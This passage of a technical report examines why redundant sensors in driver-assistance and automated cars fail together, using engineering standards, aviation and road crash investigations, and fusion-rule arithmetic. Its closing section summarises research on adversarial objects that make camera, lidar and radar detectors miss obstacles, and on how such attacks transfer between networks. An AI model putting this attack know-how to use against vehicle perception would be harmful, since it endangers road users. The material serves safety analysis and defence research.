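| Requirement | It omits a type of obstacle | Both ignore the obstacle | Yes |

A power failure is dangerous but obvious, and a separately powered part of the car can respond with an emergency stop. Most of the other failures leave both channels running and in agreement. If a shared clock stamps measurements 50 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 130 km/h is 1.8 metres closer to an obstacle than both channels report. If only the camera's clock is late, comparing the two distances can reveal the fault. If a technician aligns both sensors to a target that is one degree off, both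 misplace an object 100 metres ahead by about 1.75 metres, roughly half the width of a lane.

An omission in the requirement is even harder to notice, because each channel passes every test that engineers derive from that requirement. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody specified that the car must adapt its speed to a bad road surface, driving too fast over potholes does not count as a malfunction under ISO 26262, so engineers derive no safety requirement from it and build no protection against it.

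A car may be able to avoid an obstacle by either braking or steering, but these can share inputs too. Both depend on the car's speed estimate, which it calculates from the rotation and diameter of its wheels. Werling and colleagues note that the diameter is quite uncertain just after the car starts and becomes more certain as it drives. If the true speed is 2% above the estimate, the braking distance is about 4% longer than planned, or nearly 4 metres from 130 km/h, and the sideways acceleration in a given curve is also about 4% higher.

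The two manoeuvres also use the same tyre grip. In a simple model, the braking acceleration a and the sideways acceleration b must satisfy

a² + b² ≤ (μg)²,

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that uses 80% of its grip for braking has 60% left for steering, and a wet road reduces the total available for both. A safety argument therefore cannot treat the failure of braking and the failure of steering as independent events.

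### Faults that leave the sensors looking healthy

Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause:

- Hardware faults are damage, wear or electrical malfunctions in the sensor.
- Environmental faults come from outside, for example from weather, dirt or glare.
- Calibration faults are wrong or drifting values for the sensor's internal geometry, its position and angle on the car, or its response to the signal it receives.
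- Software faults are errors in the sensor's built-in software, before any neural network receives the data. One example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold.
- Synergistic faults arise when several faults of different kinds interact.

Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental faults under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults often involve both groups, so a team that applies each standard separately could miss the combination.

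A sensor with a calibration or software fault can keep delivering clean, plausible data. For example, if a camera's image processor gets stuck and repeats one frame, the image is sharp but shows road the car has already passed. If two cameras use the same processor software, both may get stuck under the same conditions.

The same cause can also make different kinds of sensor drift out of calibration. Possenti and colleagues cite research on temperature-induced drift in both lidar and radar, and on how vibration and heat change the alignment between sensors. A bracket that holds a camera and a lidar could bend and turn both by the same angle. Laser light from a lidar can also permanently destroy camera pixels.

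Fusion software that gives less weight to poor data can keep the car working through such faults, but it does not necessarily identify the faulty sensor. One diagnostic method in the review by Possenti and colleagues checks the camera and lidar against the radar, so it works only while the radar itself is free of faults. Public datasets are of limited help for testing these methods, because those covering adverse conditions deal mainly with weather and contain few calibration, software or combined faults.

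### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers working under ISO 26262 use dependent failure analysis to look for failures that could defeat redundancy. For the camera and radar channels, the analysis of a shared power supply might run as follows:

1. Find the shared element. The wiring diagram shows that one supply feeds both channels.
2. Trace how its failure reaches each channel. If the voltage drops, the camera's computer restarts and the radar stops transmitting, so neither channel requests braking. A short circuit in the camera could also pull down the voltage and disable the radar.
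3. Add a countermeasure. The engineers install a second supply with separate wiring, and fuses that isolate a short circuit.
4. Verify the countermeasure. They cut and short-circuit each supply in turn and check that the other channel can still brake.

Suppose two redundant channels each have hardware that fails at 1,000 FIT (failures per billion hours) and share a power supply that fails at 100 FIT. If the channels' own hardware failures are independent, the probability that both occur in the same hour is 10⁻¹². The probability that the supply fails and disables both channels is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100,000 times higher and ten times the ASIL D target of 10 FIT.

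The same four steps apply to a clock, a map or a software library. A second copy of a faulty map would not help, so the countermeasure has to use different information, for example by checking the mapped lanes against the lane markings the camera detects.

Some countermeasures work regardless of what failed upstream. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant with a limiter that caps how hard the system can steer. The limiter needs no complex perception, so it still works if the camera, map and position estimate are all wrong. But it only prevents extreme steering, and the driver has to correct smaller errors. Werling and colleagues explain that this arrangement fails when the driver is not watching the road.

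### From shared parts to shared blind spots

An engineer can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram and disconnect it to test the consequences, but the diagram does not show a blind spot that the channels share. For example, a camera's detector may miss a person lying on the road at night because its training data contained few people in that posture. The lidar software may discard the low cluster of points as road surface, and the radar may receive only a weak echo. All three channels then fail to report the person, although no part is broken and each channel fails for a different reason.

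Werling and colleagues think the main obstacle to applying ISO 26262 here is its assumption that engineers will resolve every error they identify. Engineers cannot do this for perception, so they need to know how often several channels err together. Werling and colleagues add that ISO 21448 suggests deriving component performance targets from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle, but is vague about how.

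Sari and Reuss proposed several ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. Werling and colleagues include a "dependent performance analysis" in their validation process, after a step that screens for factors affecting performance. Both proposals widen the search beyond faults to include performance insufficiencies.

For the person on the road, engineers doing an extended analysis would first look for shared conditions as well as shared parts. They would ask which postures, surfaces, distances and lighting might make each channel miss a person. They would then trace how these conditions affect each channel, perhaps by finding the height below which the lidar software discards points. As a countermeasure, they could change that threshold or add a thermal camera.

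Verification is much harder than for the power supply, because detecting one dummy provides little evidence about the next, whereas disconnecting a cable once shows a lot about the wiring. About 300 varied, independent trials without a joint miss would support a joint miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of situation tested. The extension therefore gives engineers a reason to test the channels together under suspect conditions, but it cannot show that they have thought of every such condition.

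### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and the main computer could switch to the backup if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

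Both units tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large and caused a software exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal execution. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

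The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. Switching to a healthy backup makes sense if one processor breaks at random. Here the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and a third unit of the same design would have failed as well.

The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the successful Ariane 4 flights provided no evidence about values this large. The code that failed was for aligning the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed this. They had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the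 processor's workload, believing that these values could not become too large.

The two units also shared an incomplete requirement. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against it. When engineers simulated the whole flight control system, they replaced the real units with software models. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the failure. Analysts looking for dependent failures could easily have identified the common software, but they would have needed the missing trajectory to trace the failure through it.

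### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. All seven people on board were killed. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

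According to the investigators' findings, reproduced in Albright (2016), workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors, although the cleaning procedure called for covers. Water entered the first two sensors and froze during the flight, blocking them at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were plausible for cruising, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew of the blockage.

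The flight computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 3 because it differed from the other two. The German air accident investigation bureau describes the rule in its interim report on a similar incident with an A321, a longer version of the A320 (BFU, 2015). The computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that deviates too far. While the readings from sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft.

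If two of three sensors are stuck at the same value, the healthy one always deviates from the average twice as far as they do. With readings of 4, 4 and 16 degrees, for example, the average is 8, so the stuck sensors are each 4 degrees from it and the healthy sensor is 8 degrees from it. The computers therefore reject the healthy sensor first.

Near Perpignan, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its automatic stall protection. The protection could not trigger because the readings from the two frozen sensors stayed near 4 degrees. A stall warning did sound, which indicates that sensor 3 was working, but the crew lost control while trying to recover. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, also lists as causes the improvised test, the low altitude of about 3,000 feet and the crew's failure to correct the nose-up position of the horizontal stabiliser.

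In the A321 incident, the same kind of blockage caused the opposite error. Sensors 1 and 2 froze in November 2014 as the aircraft climbed after leaving Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle that triggers the protection decreases as the aircraft flies faster. When it fell below the frozen readings, the protection forced the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The computers then rejected sensor 3, which was healthy, and a failure message identified it as faulty. Switching off the unit connected to that sensor did not help. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2 on advice from technicians on the ground. This ended the unwanted protection, and they landed safely.

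Before the Perpignan crash, two computers disagreed about the aircraft's weight. One estimated it from the angle of attack, while the other calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The cockpit displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. This comparison revealed a problem because, unlike the comparison between the three sensors, it used information that the frozen water could not affect.

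Regulators knew about simultaneous sensor errors long before the crash. In 1991, the French aviation authority (DGAC) addressed one form in *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle*, a mandatory directive for the A320. A US Department of Transportation rule also required airlines to replace flight control computers on A320-family aircraft with versions that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

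## Fusion rules and crashes into stationary vehicles

The last premise of the redundancy argument is that the car acts correctly whenever one channel is right. With two channels, no fusion rule can achieve this for both misses and false alarms, because any rule that lets a single channel trigger braking will also brake when a single channel raises a false alarm.

### What each rule costs

Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss one stopped vehicle in 1,000. Each also reports a vehicle at one in 1,000 of the harmless objects the car passes, and all errors are independent. If the car brakes when either channel reports a vehicle, it misses one only when both channels do, with probability (10⁻³)² = 10⁻⁶. It brakes needlessly when at least one channel gives a false alarm, with probability

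1 − (1 − 10⁻³)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻³.

If the car brakes only when both channels report a vehicle, the two figures swap. With a third channel of the same quality and a two-out-of-three vote, both kinds of error have probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The last column of the table shows the miss rate if each pair of channels has a failure correlation of 0.1.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses if ρ = 0.1 |
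|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Either of two | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both of two | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under the "both" rule, which requires the sensors to agree, the car misses twice as many vehicles as it would with a single sensor, so it can miss many even if the sensors fail independently. When failures are correlated, the sensors more often miss the same vehicle. The car then misses 100 times as many vehicles under the "either" rule but slightly fewer under the "both" rule.

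Requiring agreement still has the advantage of preventing many needless stops, because harmless objects are so common. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, bridges and parked cars for every vehicle that blocks its lane. Over 1,000 encounters with blocking vehicles, a car using the "either" rule would brake needlessly about 2,000 times and almost certainly miss none of the vehicles. Under the "both" rule, it would brake needlessly about once but miss two vehicles, and either miss could be fatal at motorway speed.

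A third channel improves both figures only while all three channels work. If the camera misses a vehicle because the road is dark, both other channels must report it for the vote to succeed, so the miss rate in the dark returns to 2 × 10⁻³. Near Perpignan, two frozen sensors similarly outvoted the working one.

Fusion software often combines the sensors' signals into a confidence score and acts when the score passes a threshold. If radar alone can never reach the threshold, the software in effect applies the "both" rule. The threshold can also differ between actions, since a needless warning does less harm than a needless emergency stop.

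### Why cars distrust radar echoes from stationary objects

Radar is good at separating objects that move at different speeds. When a car travels at 72 mph (116 km/h), the road, signs and bridges all approach it at 72 mph, while a lorry ahead moving at 50 mph approaches at only 22 mph and stands out. A stopped vehicle approaches at the same speed as the bridge behind it, so the radar has to tell them apart by position, which is difficult at long range. From 150 metres away, a sign hanging 5 metres above the road is less than two degrees above the horizontal, and a traffic lane is only about 1.4 degrees wide.

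According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), manufacturers may program the software to delay or even withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected, because an overpass or bridge abutment can cause a false detection. The software then waits for the camera to confirm that the object is a vehicle.

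High speed makes the problem worse because the car has to decide from further away. Ford told the NTSB that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". For this reason, the adaptive cruise control on the Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the cruise control can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt in view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the same restriction in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), but gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h).

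Needless braking is a hazard, and NHTSA investigates it as a possible defect. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may relate to unprompted braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. NHTSA also investigated Daimler trucks that drivers said had braked with nothing in the way. The manufacturer had received 315 reports that might relate to the problem, and said the vast majority of false activations were very brief.

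### Two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, steers and controls speed. On certain mapped highways the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night. On 24 February, one of them struck a Honda CR-V in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died. On 3 March, another hit a Hyundai Elantra in Philadelphia at 72 mph. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane, and both of them died. Data from the recorders in the two Fords show that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collision before impact.

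The Mach-E has a forward camera and several radars. Its software merges their data and assigns each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a score of 5. The collision warning has no such threshold, and radar alone can trigger it for moving objects. A module in the Philadelphia car stored the last two seconds of the fusion system's output.

| Seconds before impact | Fusion system's record | Confidence |
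|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary vehicle; collision warning requested | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The camera system never detected a threat, and the fusion system never requested braking. The software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it.

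The problem looks like a performance insufficiency of the camera system in a dark scene. Nothing suggests the camera was broken or covered. Its blockage checks gave normal values, and a low-resolution image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead.

Because the camera detected no threat, the NTSB considers it most likely that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar. It says the system "may not have considered this radar-only signal to be sufficient" for emergency braking. This is an inference, since the log does not show the radar's own output. The Elantra's confidence score of 0 was not necessarily due to its being stationary, because the system also gave the moving Genesis a 0.

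Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. To stop in time from 72 mph, with a deceleration of 1 g and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have had to start braking about 60 metres away, or 1.8 to 1.9 seconds before impact. The fusion system was still recording the Genesis at that point but then recorded no vehicle for a second or more, and an explanation of the crash has to account for that gap.

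No comparable record exists for the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored it had no data on the crash, possibly because the module lost power. Another recorder shows that emergency braking was switched on but that the car did not request it. Investigators therefore have no direct evidence of whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda.

Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect any manufacturer's current collision avoidance systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in the circumstances of the two crashes. They cited the limits of the industry's sensors, high speed, a stationary vehicle, the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles and night-time conditions. The NTSB did not test this statement, but concluded that the circumstances of both crashes were likely outside the capabilities of the cars' systems.

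The Mach-E had done well in safety ratings, but these covered much lower speeds. When Ford built the cars, US tests of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph (40 km/h) and European tests up to 50 mph (80 km/h). Good results at those speeds are weak evidence of how the system performs at 72 mph, where the braking distance is more than eight times as long as at 25 mph.

The NTSB attributes both crashes primarily to the drivers. In San Antonio, the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the automation. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB lists the automation's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it found that the driver did not respond because she was impaired by alcohol, whose effects cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, likely by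 a phone. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph above the limit in a work zone, and a Ford design that allowed it. The NTSB concluded that at the 45 mph limit, the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

The problem extends beyond these two cars. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise to an engineering analysis. It had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash across BlueCruise and similar Ford systems. A recurring complaint in those reports was that cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver or the emergency braking system had to brake hard. NHTSA wrote that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several similar near misses.

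### Autopilot and emergency vehicles

NHTSA had already been investigating crashes of this kind for several years. In August 2021 it opened an investigation after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. The Teslas were using Autopilot, a partial automation system that also steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviews 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways.

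In most of these crashes, the forward collision warning activated immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 250 metres away at 70 mph.

In most cases, then, some part of the car did detect the obstacle, but too late. Warnings were more common than braking. This may be because the software needs more certainty to brake than to warn, or because a warning normally comes first and some crashes left no time to brake. NHTSA's summary omits what each sensor detected, so it cannot show whether the delays came from requiring sensors to agree.

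NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with a conclusion about drivers' attention. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because data were lacking, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that 13 of these frontal crashes were fatal. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

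NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". In December 2023 Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot to improve driver warnings, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The agency recognised that Autopilot could meet situations beyond its ability to detect obstacles or plan a path, but the defect it found was the failure to keep drivers engaged.

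In both Ford's and Tesla's systems, the driver is effectively another channel under an "either" rule, since either the driver or the car can brake. The investigations suggest that this channel is not independent of the automation. A system that handles almost every situation gives drivers less reason to watch the road, so they are less likely to notice when it fails. Monitoring could confirm that a driver was present, but not that the driver would react. More detailed data were available for 11 of the 16 crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles. In all 11, the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand.

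Driverless cars do not have this channel. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA reports that driverless vehicles have driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The agency calls on developers to fix the problem immediately.

### Correlated misses or a rule that requires agreement

One of two possible explanations for the gap in the Philadelphia log is that neither sensor detected the Elantra in time. The Genesis could have been a common cause, because a car ahead can block both the camera's and the radar's view. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, but two seconds before impact it was already about 4.7 metres to the right and slightly beyond the Elantra, so it was probably no longer blocking the sensors' view.

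The other explanation is that the radar received an echo much earlier and the software discarded it because the object was stationary and the camera had not confirmed it. The log would look the same in either case. It contains the fusion system's output for the vehicle it identified as directly ahead and the camera's threat assessment, but no list of what the radar had picked up. Ford's requirement of high confidence from the combined sensors makes the second explanation plausible, and the late radar detection is consistent with it, but neither shows that the radar received an earlier echo.

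The two explanations can also overlap. Software may discard the most stationary radar echoes at high speed, while the camera performs worst at night. On a fast night drive, the radar channel will then often report nothing when the camera also misses the stationary vehicle. An engineer who compares the channels' object lists will find correlated misses, even if the radar antenna received a clear echo every time. These misses count as correlated sensor failure only if the radar channel is defined to include the software that filters its echoes, not just the antenna.

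The remedy depends on the cause. If the software is discarding good radar echoes, engineers can change the rule, for example by letting the radar alone trigger a warning or gentle braking while the car waits for the camera. This would cause more false alarms, though milder ones. If neither sensor picks up the vehicle, no fusion rule can detect it, and the car needs another kind of sensor or a lower speed.

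To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need each sensor's detections from before the fusion step and any reason the software had for rejecting them. The recording would need to cover more than two seconds, since a car travelling at 72 mph must start braking almost two seconds before impact to stop in time. Engineers could also reconstruct the scene on a dark test track, with and without a car that swerves away at the last moment, and run the recorded signals through different fusion rules. If the car would brake in time under the "either" rule but not under the "both" rule, the requirement for agreement caused the failure.

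Records of many failures would help to measure the correlation. Suppose that two channels each miss a vehicle with probability p and both miss it with probability P. Under the "both" rule, the car fails with probability 2p − P, so the share of its failures in which both channels missed is

P ÷ (2p − P).

If two detectors each fail with probability p = 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, both fail in about one of every 2,000 cases where at least one fails. With a failure correlation of 0.4, about what the camera and lidar detectors in the nuScenes test showed, both fail in about one of every four such cases. A few dozen well-recorded cases could therefore be enough to distinguish strong correlation from independence. They would have to include near misses, because an attentive driver often prevents the crash. One crash with an incomplete log is not enough to estimate how often both detectors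 fail together.

US law does not require cars to record this kind of data. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers record at least whether the automation was available, when it engaged or refused to activate, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. That would help investigators reconstruct a crash, but the recommended minimum does not include what each sensor detected, so a car could comply without recording whether its radar had detected the obstacle.

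### The US braking standard

Automatic emergency braking is already on nearly all new light vehicles in the United States, thanks to a voluntary commitment that 20 manufacturers have now completed, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In May 2024 NHTSA added a binding performance requirement, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. According to the NTSB, it requires a car to:

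- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h)
- apply emergency braking at speeds up to about 90 mph (145 km/h), with no set reduction in speed above 62 mph
- avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph (73 km/h).

The NTSB writes that these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. At the speeds of the two BlueCruise crashes, the standard would have required the cars to brake but not to avoid the collision. Braking could still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

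The standard applies to the whole car, so a manufacturer cannot meet it just by showing that one sensor detected the obstacle. The sensors, the fusion rule and the brakes have to work together. But a limited set of track tests cannot show that misses are as rare as one in a million.

Most vehicles must currently comply by 1 September 2029, a date NHTSA confirmed when it made minor amendments in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. It explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Ford said it would not expect such systems to respond to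 a stationary vehicle in these conditions.

The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA is accepting comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and has specifically asked for data on needless braking and its risks.

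## Adversarial inputs that defeat several channels at once

People can make objects specifically to escape detection, whereas nobody arranged the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia for that purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer, often in a way people would hardly notice. It can be a digital image or a physical object, such as a road sign with stickers on it. If one object can defeat all of a car's channels, redundancy offers little protection against someone who puts it on the road.

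### Why an attack on one network often fools another

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another. A common explanation is that training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right label, including faint textures that people ignore. Many of these patterns are reliable in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can erase or reverse them. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them for one network often misleads the other.

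One attack can defeat two networks even if the overlap in how they use their inputs is not large. Suppose two simple networks each add up 10,000 faint cues of equal weight, and an attacker can shift every cue by one small unit. Shifting each cue in the direction that hurts the first network changes its total by 10,000 units. If the second network uses 60% of the cues in the same way and 40% in the opposite way, its total changes by 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000 units. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change either total by only about 100 units. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows how two networks can withstand random noise and still fail under the same attack.

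In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) adjusted a computer-generated pedestrian until YOLOv10x, a camera detector, missed it in 68% of trials. The attack transferred to DINO, a detector with a different design that was not used in the adjustment. DINO missed the same pedestrian in 58% of trials.

### When someone chooses the input

A failure probability is an average over the situations that occur in ordinary driving. Two independent channels might both miss a hazard only once in 100 million encounters, but an attacker can cause such a failure deliberately by finding one object that both channels miss and placing it in front of the car.

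Suppose that attackers interfere with a share a of all encounters and succeed with probability s, and that both channels fail with probability P in the rest. The overall probability of joint failure is then

(1 − a)P + as.

With P = 10⁻⁸ and s = 0.9, attacks on one encounter in a million raise the joint failure probability to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 90 times P. That exceeds the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the stopped-vehicle example. Past driving is a poor basis for estimating the attack rate a, because a depends on people's intentions and could rise sharply if a working method became widely known.

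In their main experiment, Li and colleagues digitally inserted their figure into 50 moments from nuScenes recordings, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car and seen from four sides. One detector used only the camera, and the other combined camera and lidar. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates.

| Figure | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
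|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Adjusted against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| Adjusted against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% | 13% |
| Adjusted against both | 68% | 96% | 64% | 65% |

In every row the joint miss rate is close to the product of the two separate miss rates, so within each row the misses look almost independent. An engineer who tested only with ordinary figures would have found a joint miss rate of 1% and no sign of dependence, which is correct for those figures. The attacker is the common cause here, raising both miss rates at once as fog does in the earlier example.

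The sample is small. Both detectors use camera images, so they are not fully separate channels. Li and colleagues needed only the detectors' final outputs, not knowledge of their inner workings.

### Attacks on every sensor

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it can mislead a camera while hardly affecting the lidar data. To defeat both sensors, an attacker has to change something that both measure.

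In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a toy car and a bench, because shape affects both the camera image and the laser echoes. They inserted these objects digitally into 100 recorded driving scenes. They targeted the camera and lidar networks of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and the public camera detector YOLOv3. In each pair of camera and lidar networks, both networks missed the altered object in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pair. Every pair detected all of the unaltered objects.

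Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so in a successful attack no rule for fusing their outputs could have detected it.

The deliberate changes moved points on the cone's surface by only about 3.4 centimetres on average, and 105 survey participants generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original. Both networks missed the cone in 100% of scenes with these changes, but in only 8% with random changes of about the same size. A joint miss rate of 8% would already be alarming in a safety case, but testing with randomly dented cones would still greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

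Cao and colleagues also printed some of the objects. In a lidar-only test, they drove a car around a printed cube 75 centimetres wide. An older Apollo lidar network detected the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. To test both sensors, they printed the cone at about one-seventh scale and placed it on a model road. The camera and lidar networks both missed it at 18 of 20 positions. All the positions were equivalent to a distance of only 3 to 3.5 metres from a full-sized car.

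In a driving simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs. It stopped in front of the ordinary cone every time.

The defences that Cao and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66%. Retraining a camera network on altered objects lowered the rate for the bench to 69%. They note that attackers who know about such smoothing can evade it.

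An object's shape affects radar echoes too, though adding radar might make an attack harder. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked camera, lidar and radar at the same time with a single type of cheap object. In their experiments with a real test vehicle, two small objects were enough to continuously hide another vehicle from the test vehicle's perception system.

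The argument that sensors with different physics fail separately may hold for natural conditions. But an attacker can design one object that exploits a weakness in each sensor, even if no weather or road would ever trigger all of those weaknesses together.

### Attacks on the sensor that the network trusts most

An attacker can sometimes defeat a perception system without defeating every sensor. Many systems feed the data from all sensors into a single network, which produces one list of objects. These systems have several sensors but only one perception channel, because every detection depends on the shared network. If that network relies heavily on one sensor, disturbing that sensor may be enough.

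In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) compared attacks on one sensor with attacks on both. They placed a computer-generated object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes and counted how many previously detected cars two open-source detectors then missed. EPNet merges camera and lidar data within one network. Frustum PointNet first uses the camera image to locate possible cars, then examines only the lidar points there.

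| Object on the roof | Cars hidden from EPNet | Cars hidden from Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 5% | 24% |
| Altered for the lidar only | 6% | 34% |
| Altered for the camera only | 49% | 43% |
| Altered for both | 63% | 56% |

Against EPNet, the lidar attack was hardly more effective than a plain sphere, while the camera attack hid almost half of the cars. The lidar was still measuring those cars, but its data did not outweigh the misleading image. Frustum PointNet uses the sensors in sequence. If the camera stage proposes no car, the software never processes the lidar points, so the detector needs both sensors to work.

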